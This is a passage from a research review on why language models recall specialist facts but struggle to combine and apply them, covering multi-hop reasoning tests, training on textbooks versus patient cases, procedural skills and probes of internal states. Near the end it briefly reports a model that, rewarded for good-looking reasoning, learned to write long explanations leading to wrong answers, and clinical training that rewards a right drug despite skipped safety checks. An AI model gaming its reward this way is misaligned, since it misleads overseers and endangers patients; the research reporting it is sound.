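| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.6% | 12.4% | 6.8% | 77.4% |
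| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 99.4% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 99.3% | 12.6% | 6.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.6% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 79.5% |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap on chained biomedical questions is 87.2 points (99.6 − 12.4). Larger models did somewhat better on these questions, but the improvement was small compared with the gap.

The intersection scores are much higher because those questions hardly require the model to combine facts. Both training questions about carriers have the answer ALB, so a model that recalls only what carries acitretin will answer correctly.

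The chained scores depend partly on how many facts the model has to learn at once. When Dai and colleagues taught only the facts needed for a single chained question, models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters answered 30–61% of the questions correctly, though the marking was also more lenient. The Qwen models reached about 60% when training adjusted all their parameters, and about a third when it adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The Llama models stayed at about 30% either way.

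Some models in these smaller experiments also memorised the facts well before they learned to use them. With the lighter training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 11 passes through the training text to memorise the facts. When it learned to answer the chained question reliably, it did so from about the 17th pass. An experimenter who stops training as soon as a model can repeat the facts may therefore underestimate what it could learn to do with them.

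### Moving a fact to another layer

To find out whether the models held the missing information in a layer where they could not use it, Dai and colleagues developed a method called self-patching. For the question about the embryo, it works like this:

1. Run the question and record the internal state of the word "embryo" at every layer.
2. Run the question again, but at one layer replace the state of "embryo" with the state from another layer.
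3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model answers "mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied state comes from the same model and the same question, so the procedure adds no new facts. The next table compares this procedure with two alternatives on the chained biomedical questions. In one, the model writes out its steps. In the other, the researchers copy in a state from an unrelated question to test whether just any disturbance would help.

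| Model | No help | Written steps | State from an unrelated question | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The self-patching scores are upper bounds because the researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. They could identify the successful pair only because they knew the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, which allows 36 × 35 = 1,260 altered runs for each question. With so many attempts, some answers will be right by chance. The comparison with unrelated states does not fully correct for this, because it allowed only one attempt per layer.

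The locations of the successful copies are better evidence. These copies mostly moved a state from an early or late layer into a middle one, and copying into the last layers never helped. The same pairs of layers also tended to work (correlation 0.80) when the researchers took the state of "embryo" from the single-fact question used in training. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

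Dai and colleagues conclude that the models store new facts in early and late layers but combine facts in the middle ones. Their explanation differs from the one that the first fact arrives too late, because moving a state forward from an early layer also helped.

They then built the idea into training by adding a penalty that pulls the state of a word like "embryo" halfway through the layers towards its state three quarters of the way through. The penalty uses the same two layers for every question, and training includes no chained questions, so nobody needs to know the answers in advance. Accuracy on chained questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the Llama model of the same size, with little or no loss of memorised facts. For the Qwen model, this is about a fifth of the improvement that seemed possible from self-patching.

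Writing out the steps helped more than this, and the gain grew with model size, from 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 17 at 3 billion and 27 at 7 billion. But a model that knows 99.6% of the facts should be able to score much higher than 39% by recalling one fact and then the other. Fine-tuning on short answers may have made the models worse at writing out steps, and the researchers marked any response without the label "Answer:" as wrong. On intersection questions, asking for steps lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 77% to 40%. Balesni and colleagues' models, which had seen examples of written steps in training, did not have this difficulty.

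### When larger models do worse

In some conditions, making a model larger first improves its ability to combine facts and then harms it. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts that link people, places and other things. They held back facts that a model could infer from the rest. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The models had to choose the missing person or thing from ten options without writing out any steps.

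As the models grew, they fitted the training facts better, but their error on the held-back facts fell and then rose again. The smallest models could not represent the network well enough. The largest ones overfitted, adapting so closely to the training facts that they became worse at inferring new ones.

This happened only after long training. In most of the experiments with artificial graphs, the models trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each. With 100,000 facts in a graph, they saw each fact about 100 times, always in the same form. Larger models could match the best result if their training stopped earlier. The curve was much clearer when random numbers replaced the names of people and places than when the facts were ordinary sentences.

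Wang and colleagues define the best size as the smallest one that reaches the lowest error, and relate it to the complexity of the graph:

H = N (log λ + R)

H is the graph's search entropy, the amount of information in a random walk along its links, summed over all N people, places and things. The term log λ is larger when more routes lead onward from a typical point, and R is larger when the types of link along the way are harder to predict. The best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of H.

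This equals 0.008 bits per parameter, far below the two bits that Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store. The two figures measure different kinds of information, so their ratio does not mean that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as recall.

Wang and colleagues warn that their results do not apply directly to pretraining on ordinary text, which usually presents facts in many forms and repeats most of them far less often. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of specialist facts is closer to their experiments. But when Dai and colleagues trained models on the same 1,000 facts 50 times, the larger models still did slightly better on chained biomedical questions. There is no good evidence yet that larger language models are worse at combining specialist facts.

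### Frontier models and written steps

Frontier models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions link facts that rarely appear together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

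| Model, answering at once | Questions with two facts | Questions with three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro's result is less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its thinking. Greenblatt marked any response with visible thinking as wrong, and estimates a chance of just under 10% that hidden thinking greatly inflated the score. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. None of the models did much better than chance on questions that required combining four facts.

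The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers give the model more computation before it answers, as the repeated "Let me think." did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Adding the numbers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60%.

The ability seems to develop late. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, a later paper in the series that measured how many facts models can store, reported on tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, named someone else born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Only the largest models, at about 50%, clearly beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years, although every model was almost perfect when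 the prompt stated the year directly. In Greenblatt's test, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 could combine two or three facts perfectly if the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated them. Its size is not public, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from parameters.

Thinking almost closed the gap for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single questions and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could think. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had larger gaps in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study, but its prompts contained ten examples instead of a question. Some of those failures may come from misunderstanding the task, since a model that sees film titles paired with years might reasonably give the year of the film instead of the director's birth year.

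The difficulty also depends on how the facts must be combined. Without thinking, Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death, 85.7% of the time. When it had to use the sum to look up a third fact, by naming the element with that atomic number, it succeeded only 7.3% of the time.

Diagnosing pancreatitis from a full set of findings mostly requires combining facts that don't depend on each other, because the pain and the lipase level are separate criteria. Choosing a treatment from the same findings requires steps in sequence, because the model must identify the disease before it can recall how to treat it. A small model that answers immediately is therefore more likely to fail at the treatment than at the diagnosis, even if it can recall every fact on its own.

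Trouble combining recalled facts probably explains little of the gap between exams and practice for a frontier model that thinks. However, all of these tests specify which facts to connect. The question about *Imagine* refers to a performer and then a spouse, but a patient with abdominal pain does not mention lipase. Thinking lets a model use one fact to find the next only if the model can identify which fact to look for.

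## Whether training text teaches facts without procedures

A model has to identify which fact a problem requires before it can recall it, and training text may not teach this well. Textbooks and reference works contain facts, but experts less often write down the steps they take, such as which question a doctor asks first or which result would change their approach. If training text mostly lacks these steps, models will learn facts better than procedures, and a larger model trained on the same text will have the same weakness.

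Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose a version of this hypothesis in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Their survey lists diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices among the knowledge that training text covers sparsely. They also cite a study in which openly released models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs. That result fits the hypothesis, but the models may instead have failed because they had learned too little about the diseases.

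### How much procedure the training text contains

The web contains many instructions. *How2Everything* (2026) extracts 351,000 step-by-step procedures on 14 topics from about 980,000 web documents. This total does not show how many of the procedures describe specialist work, and a repair guide is much easier to write than instructions for examining a patient with abdominal pain.

Models also seem to learn from procedures in their training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how much each training document influenced a model's answers. When two questions required the same calculation with different numbers, largely the same documents influenced both answers, which suggests that the model had learned a general method from them. But while textbooks often work through calculations in full, they rarely do so for a diagnosis that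 begins with a vague complaint.

### Training on textbooks or patient cases

Fan and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly by training models on equal amounts of medical textbook material and patient cases. The textbook material included textbook passages, questions about drugs and diseases, and exam questions that don't mention a patient. The patient cases included exam questions that describe a patient and tasks based on hospital records. In the hospital tasks, the researchers hid later events in the patient's stay, so the model had to work with what the doctors knew at the time.

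They trained five versions each of Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion): one on textbook material, one on cases and three on mixtures of the two. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5. The last column shows results for the version that Alibaba, its developer, had already trained to follow instructions.

| Test | No added training | Textbooks | Cases | Three quarters textbooks, one quarter cases | Alibaba's version |
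|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam | 50.4 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | not reported |
| Main diagnosis | 72 | 76 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Hospital department | 34 | 59 | 73 | 70 | 50 |
| Discharge destination | 15 | 26 | 52 | 53 | 43 |
| Discharge drugs | 19.4 | 16.2 | 30.2 | 23.0 | 16.0 |

The textbook and case versions did equally well on the exam, but the case version did better on every hospital task. A small share of cases produced most of this gain, except in predicting which drugs the patient would take home. Llama showed a similar pattern. Its case version scored 72% on the main diagnosis and 57% on discharge destination, while its textbook version scored 55% and 31%. Fan and colleagues conclude that models learn both facts and how to use them from cases, but mainly facts from textbooks.

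### What the cases taught

The training cases and the hospital tests came from the same database, so the case versions had already been trained on similar tasks and records. Alibaba's version had no such training but still chose the right discharge destination 43% of the time, far more often than the textbook version. Much of the case version's lead on this task may therefore come from having learned what kind of answer is expected. Familiarity with the format explains less of the case version's lead on discharge drugs, where Alibaba's version did no better than the textbook version, but that lead could also come from learning the hospital's prescribing habits from its records.

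If the cases had taught a general method, they should also have helped with patients from other sources. The Qwen version trained on cases led by 4.4 points on MedMCQA's exam questions about patients, but MedMCQA had supplied some of the training cases. It led by only 0.5 and 0.7 points on patient questions from two other collections. The Llama version trained on cases led by 3.0 points on one of these collections and trailed by 1.6 on the other. All the questions were multiple-choice, so a test on another hospital's records would be more informative.

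Chance may also explain some of the differences. The scores for diagnosis, department and discharge destination are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 patients per task. With so few patients, chance could easily explain Qwen's seven-point lead in diagnosis, but not its 26-point lead in discharge destination.

Fan and colleagues offer another explanation, that textbooks train a model to go from a disease to its symptoms, while cases train it to go from the evidence to a diagnosis. To test this, they asked questions in both directions about diseases that appeared in both the textbooks and the cases.

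| Task for Qwen2.5 | Textbooks | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Give the symptoms of a disease | 64.7 | 57.7 |
| Define a medical term | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| Name a disease from typical symptoms | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| Name a disease from unusual symptoms | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| Diagnose a patient from a hospital record | 76 | 83 |

They summarise these results with a direction bias index:

index = (average score from concept to attributes − average score from evidence to diagnosis) / overall average

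The index was +0.09 for the textbook version, −0.09 for the case version and −0.02 for an equal mixture. The differences are small, but all five go in the expected direction.

This makes the experiment weaker evidence about procedures. As with the reversal curse, the model may have learned the same facts from the cases, but in the order that diagnosis requires. The hospital tasks also provided the record and required a decision, so they did not test whether a model can choose which examination or blood test to request.

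The models' mistakes suggest that missing facts were still a large part of the problem. When Fan and colleagues sorted the Qwen models' wrong answers by cause, about 70% came from a lack of knowledge, whether the model had trained on textbooks or on cases. The model trained on cases made slightly fewer of these errors than the one trained on textbooks (182 against 195), so the cases seem to have taught facts as well.

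### Supplying facts or procedures with the question

Another way to test what a model lacks is to add information to the prompt. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, had GPT-5.2 write two short paragraphs for each problem in a set of difficult mathematics, science and programming problems. One paragraph gave relevant facts, and the other described how to approach that type of problem. Neither was supposed to give away the answer. The table shows how many points each type of paragraph added on average.

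| Model | Facts | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| The same model, trained to think | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| The same model, trained to think | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| The same model, trained to think | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Relevant facts helped models almost as much as procedures did, although Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack guidance more than facts. The comparison favoured procedures, because the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the procedure as a hint for solving the question but told it not to connect the facts to the question. GPT-5.2 also chose which facts were relevant, which is part of an expert's work.

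Wu and colleagues then built a collection of 32 million short procedures from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for models to look up. This improved results in mathematics and programming more than in specialist science. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.6% to 44.4% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 48.4% to 52.2%, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's fell from 69.9% to 67.4%. The first score in each pair is for the same model making the same number of attempts without the procedures.

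*Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025, revised 2026) separated facts from procedures in medicine and law. GPT-5 wrote a short guide to each group of similar exam questions, with the necessary facts, a procedure and a list of common mistakes. One guide covers toxic megacolon, a dangerous widening of the colon. It states that a plain x-ray can confirm the condition and that colonoscopy is unsafe, then gives the procedure, which is to start with an x-ray and do a CT scan only if the diagnosis is still unclear.

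Five small models read the five most relevant guides before answering each question. Their average score on MedQA rose from 64.3% to 74.9%. Reading textbook passages instead raised it to 68.1%. In law, the guides raised the average from 50.9% to 54.2%. The guides did not just give away the medical answers. When the researchers hid the question, models that read the guides chose the right option 38.4% of the time, about as often as models that read the passages (39.8%).

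To find out which part of the guides helped, Alkiek and colleagues asked each question five times without them. They assumed that a model lacked a fact if it was wrong every time, and that it had what it needed but could not settle on an answer if it was sometimes right. Given only the facts, models correctly answered 20% of the MedQA questions they had always got wrong. Letting them think, or taking a majority vote over several answers, corrected less than 7% of these errors. The procedures helped only when a model was sometimes right. Missing facts therefore seem to be the larger problem for small models on medical exams.

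GPT-5 also judged whether each text contained the fact that decided the question. When both the passages and the guides contained it, the models corrected 58% of their wrong answers after reading the passages and 65% after reading the guides. Reading the fact in its textbook form was therefore enough for most of these corrections. The remaining difference may come from the procedure, the list of mistakes or the lack of distracting details. But a procedure can add little to an exam question that already supplies the patient's details and the possible answers.

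### Supplying procedures for longer tasks

Procedures can matter more in longer professional tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 such tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions for handling a type of task. The folders may also include code, templates and reference material, but they do not contain the solution to the particular task. Across 18 combinations of model and software, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

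The gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science, 14.2 in finance, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills helped most in the fields whose procedures pretraining covers least. This supports the hypothesis that training text teaches facts without procedures, although they did not measure what the training text contained.

The average gain probably overstates how much skills generally help, because the researchers dropped proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The folders also contain more than procedures, and the most useful ones often included working code, reliable data sources or the exact file format that a task required. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points, while very long documentation raised it by only 0.7.

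The researchers also had three agents write their own skills before starting work. Their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than without any skills. The drop could mean that the agents lacked the procedures, since writing them down should have helped if they only needed a reminder. It doesn't prove this, because the agents sometimes never opened the files they had written, and the writing took effort away from the task.

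### Whether small or large models gain more

A model also needs some skill to follow a procedure. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) tests this on 80 problems in scientific programming. The researchers compared a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's successful and failed attempts and turned the differences into general advice, such as how to keep arrays of numbers in the right shape. With this advice in the prompt, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17 problems instead of 12. The 9-billion-parameter model solved seven with or without it.

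This result brings to mind Ryle's argument that applying a maxim takes skill beyond knowing it. A model has to recognise when the advice is relevant and turn it into working code. However, the two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

The researchers then had the larger model write solutions while following the advice, and trained the smaller model on them. The smaller model solved 16 of the 80 problems without advice in the prompt. A second copy, trained on solutions that the larger model wrote without the advice, solved 11. But most of the improvement was on the 50 problems that the researchers had used to develop the advice or choose the training method. On the other 30, the first copy solved three, the second solved two, and the original model solved one, so there is little evidence yet that the smaller model learned a general skill.

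The experiments disagree about which models benefit most:

| Help supplied | Smaller model's gain in points | Larger model's gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Guides to medical exam questions | 15.9 (Qwen3.5, 2 billion) | 5.3 (Qwen3.5, 4 billion) |
| Procedures for difficult problems, thinking models | 10.1 (Qwen2.5, 7 billion) | 2.8 (Qwen2.5, 32 billion) |
| Advice on scientific programming | 0.0 (Qwen3.5, 9 billion) | 6.3 (Qwen3.6, 27 billion) |
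| Skills for professional tasks | 17.2 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 23.2 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The type of task may explain this. Smaller models gained more when the text addressed a short, well-defined question and often contained a fact they lacked, while larger models gained more when they had to apply general instructions over many steps.

Smaller models also had more room to improve on the medical exam. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 33% of the points it had been missing and the 4-billion one 25%, but in the Gemma family the larger model gained slightly more (32% against 29%). On the professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 13.6 points from skills, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 in the same software. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested 30 of these tasks and found that the more capable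 model gained more. GPT-5.5 gained 26.7–36.0 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash 18.0–26.0, depending on how they presented the skills. Those two models come from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about size.

### Learning procedures through practice

A model may be able to learn an unwritten procedure through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. This training provides the practice that Chen and Qu considered necessary for learning procedural rules.

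Skills learned this way can carry over to other subjects. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model further training on logic puzzles but no mathematics problems. The model first learned types of reasoning steps from worked puzzles, and reinforcement learning then taught it to join these steps into longer chains of calculating and checking. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16% to 36%.

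But reinforcement learning may mostly make a model better at choosing among methods it already has. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images, training on worked medical examples increased the range of problems a model could solve in several attempts. Reinforcement learning mainly made correct answers more frequent on familiar kinds of image, and helped little on unfamiliar kinds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes mixed evidence. Some models solved a narrower range of problems after reinforcement learning, while longer training extended the range on some difficult tasks.

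### Fields where answers are hard to check

A program can check a sum, but it usually can't check a treatment plan or a legal opinion. Practice on checkable tasks can therefore close the gap between recalling knowledge and applying it in fields like medicine and law only if the skill transfers to those fields.

Researchers disagree about how well training in one subject improves performance in others, even on tasks whose answers can be checked. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks mathematics among the subjects that help others least, while *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that mathematics helps others most. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, so the benefit probably depends on more than the subject.

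In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of transfer to open-ended answers. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, using a program to check its answers. They trained another on ordinary conversation, scoring its answers with a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

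| Test | Before training | After practising mathematics | After practising conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (specialist science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Practising mathematics greatly improved the model's open-ended answers, though practising conversation improved them about twice as much. Practising mathematics did not improve the model's performance in specialist science, perhaps because it taught no new scientific facts. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points in science from practising mathematics, but this could be chance. Practising conversation seemed to help with science, but the gain disappeared when Yin and colleagues used smaller reward models. Conversation is also a poor substitute for professional work,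 since people may prefer an answer for its style.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained on medical tasks, using marking criteria that software had repeatedly tested and repaired. The model's scores also rose on professional tasks outside medicine, by 7.4 points in finance, 5.6 in law, 11.0 in consulting and 13.2 in chemistry. A model trained with unrepaired criteria gained an average of 1.2 points on the finance and law tasks, compared with 6.6 for the model trained with repaired criteria.

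Practice on medical tasks probably didn't teach the model much law. It may have taught a more general skill, such as covering every part of a complicated request, which would earn points in any field where graders reward complete answers. The model was still far from expert, scoring only 25.5% on the finance and law tasks.

Developers can also make specialist knowledge checkable. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) describes a method that does this for three fields, including medicine and law, and improves models' reasoning in them. The rewards need careful design, because when the researchers rewarded good-looking reasoning even if the answer was wrong, a model learned to write long explanations that led to incorrect answers.

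Rewarding only the answer has the opposite weakness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of medical training has largely treated the model's response as a finished product, while many clinical decisions depend on what the doctor checked first. Before prescribing a drug, for example, a doctor may need to check the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A model that skips these checks but happens to name the right drug would still receive the full reward, so the training could reinforce a dangerous habit. To teach the procedure, developers would have to reward the checks as well as the prescription.

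## From a correct judgement to a correct action

A model can work out what a problem requires and still do the wrong thing. Researchers have looked for this failure by comparing a model's answers with its internal states, its decisions with its written reasoning, and the advice it can give with what people do after consulting it. Some of the largest reported gaps shrink when the comparison is fairer. Larger models avoid some of these errors. Thinking often makes more difference than size, but it can also lead a model to act when it should not. Some of the most serious failures occur when members of the public have to describe a problem to a model and use its advice.

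### Reading a judgement from a model's internal states

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for medical knowledge that a model does not express. They gave 400 short cases to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model identified 65 of these (45.1%). The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones, and it achieved an AUROC of 98.2%.

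AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier ranks cases. A probe with an AUROC of 98.2% has a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would produce an AUROC of 50%.

The probe classified 96.3% of all cases correctly and the model's answers classified 70.3% correctly, a gap of 26 points on the same measure. Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the information in the model and its answers, which they get by subtracting the share of hazards the model caught (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). These figures aren't comparable, because the share of hazards caught depends on how readily the model flags cases as hazardous and AUROC does not. A model that flagged every case would catch 100% of the hazards even if it could not tell hazardous cases from safe ones.

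Some of the remaining gap may come from the marking. Software searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the model's task was to advise a care coordinator, so it often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the software missed. With a better list of phrases, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazardous. The other half were real messages about patients, of which only 6% were hazardous. A classifier that called every doctor-written case hazardous and every real message safe would be right 80% of the time, more often than the model's own answers. The probe's 96.3% is higher, so it must have detected more than the source. But it already reached an AUROC of 96.4% at the first layer, where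 the model has done little processing, so much of what it detected may be in the wording of the cases. Testing the probe on each source separately would show how much the difference between the sources helped it.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A successful probe shows that a model contains a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a message contains a number even if the model's advice never depends on that. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the signal that carries it and see whether the answer changes.

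Basu and colleagues tried this in four ways. The most successful method shifted Qwen's internal states away from those typical of missed hazards and towards those typical of caught ones. The strongest shift corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. A weaker shift corrected five and lost five, which was no better than a random shift. Another method amplified 20 internal features associated with hazards and changed no answers. The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a model with built-in concepts that can be adjusted. Suppressing its hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, fewer than the 26 corrected by suppressing random concepts.

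The researchers conclude that the models contain knowledge they do not act on, and that current methods cannot reliably make them act on it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were not using these signals to decide. Some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of wording, because by the better marking Qwen had already caught about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in a game where the best move is always known. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to cross a small grid, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before the model began thinking, a probe could tell with 100% accuracy whether it had the key. But editing the model's internal states during its reasoning had only a limited effect on its next move. Inserting reasoning from a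 different decision had a much stronger effect, and the model's move tended to follow the inserted text. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still chose to move into it.

Okcu and colleagues measure how far a move departs from the model's apparent beliefs with this formula:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

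They calculate both values from the probe's estimate of the model's belief about its position. Thinking reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probes identified the model's position and whether it had the key less accurately after thinking. Thinking therefore seems to have improved the match between belief and action without making the beliefs more precise. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the researchers had to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each position. Their estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves before thinking and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions.

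In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the internal signal for a judgement with the signal for the matching action. They tested four models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and factual questions. A model counted as needing a tool (a calculator or a search engine) if it answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without the tool. When offered the tool, the models made the wrong choice about whether to use it on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions.

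One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and another predicted whether the model would use it. In the late layers, just before the model began its answer, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the model's internal states, so strengthening the "tool needed" signal there would hardly strengthen the "use the tool" signal. Cheng and colleagues found that in most wrong choices, the model's internal states correctly indicated whether it needed the tool, but its action did not match. However, they define need strictly, so even if a model solves a problem nine times out of ten unaided, answering without a calculator counts as a wrong choice.

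Model size had no consistent effect on the share of wrong choices. On arithmetic, that share fell from 54.0% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 38.5% in the 8-billion one, but rose from 26.5% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 41.7% in the 8-billion one. The larger Qwen model used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the problems.

### Reasoning that mentions the right step

Researchers can compare written reasoning with a decision more directly because they can read it without a probe. In the cancer-treatment test mentioned in the first section, nine frontier models made 2,005 decisions based on American treatment guidelines and published cases of colorectal cancer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* reports that mismatches between reasoning and decision were most common in cautious models. Qwen 3.6-Plus's reasoning and decision did not match in 9.1%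 of its answers, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The mismatch often arose when a guideline allowed two or three treatments. The model would list the right one and then ask for more information. In other cases it identified the genetic test result that should settle the choice, but still presented several treatments side by side. The scoring software counted a judgement as correct if the reasoning mentioned the right step, but a model that lists three treatments may not have judged any of them to be best. In some of these cases, therefore, the model failed to reach a judgement rather than failing to act on one.

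Even if every mismatch were a failure to act, mismatches would explain only a small part of the models' mistakes. Qwen 3.6-Plus gave fully correct answers on about 31% of the items, so mismatches account for roughly 13% of the rest. The models did worse at recognising that a patient belonged under a different part of a guideline. GPT-5.5 did best, but it made only 14.0% of these decisions correctly, and six of the nine models scored below 3%. These failures look more like a missing procedure, because the model did not identify which set of rules to apply.

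Training models to be more decisive could make their decisions worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest mismatch between its reasoning and its decisions, partly because it committed to an answer more readily, whether or not the answer was right. On 20.9% of the guideline items, it acted when it should have asked for more information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, compared with 4.2–7.7% for the seven cautious models. It also gave fewer correct answers on the guidelines than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (15.8% against 23.0%).

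### Naming a strategy and carrying it out

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) tested two OpenAI models on written questions about a classic pricing game. Two cafés choose where to open and what to charge, and each customer goes to the café with the lower total of price and walking cost. Three of the questions required the models to infer hidden information, such as a rival's costs, from the market's results. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer named the right economic principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

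| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini (thinks) |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right principle | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| Carried it out correctly | 0% | 18.5% |
| Named it but did not carry it out | 29.6% | 29.6% |

Each figure comes from only 27 answers. GPT-5-mini did better overall than GPT-4.1-mini, but the last row suggests that it was hardly better at applying a principle it had named. It named the right principle in ten answers and failed to apply it in eight of them. Three of its five correct results came from answers that did not name the right principle. GPT-4.1-mini named the right principle in eight answers and failed to apply it in all eight.

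Singh also tried a prompt that asked for the principles, then predictions, then a decision, and concludes that it "fully closes" GPT-5-mini's gap. Both of the model's scores were 25.9% with this prompt, but partly because it named the right principle less often than before. In 14.8% of its answers, it still named the principle without carrying it out.

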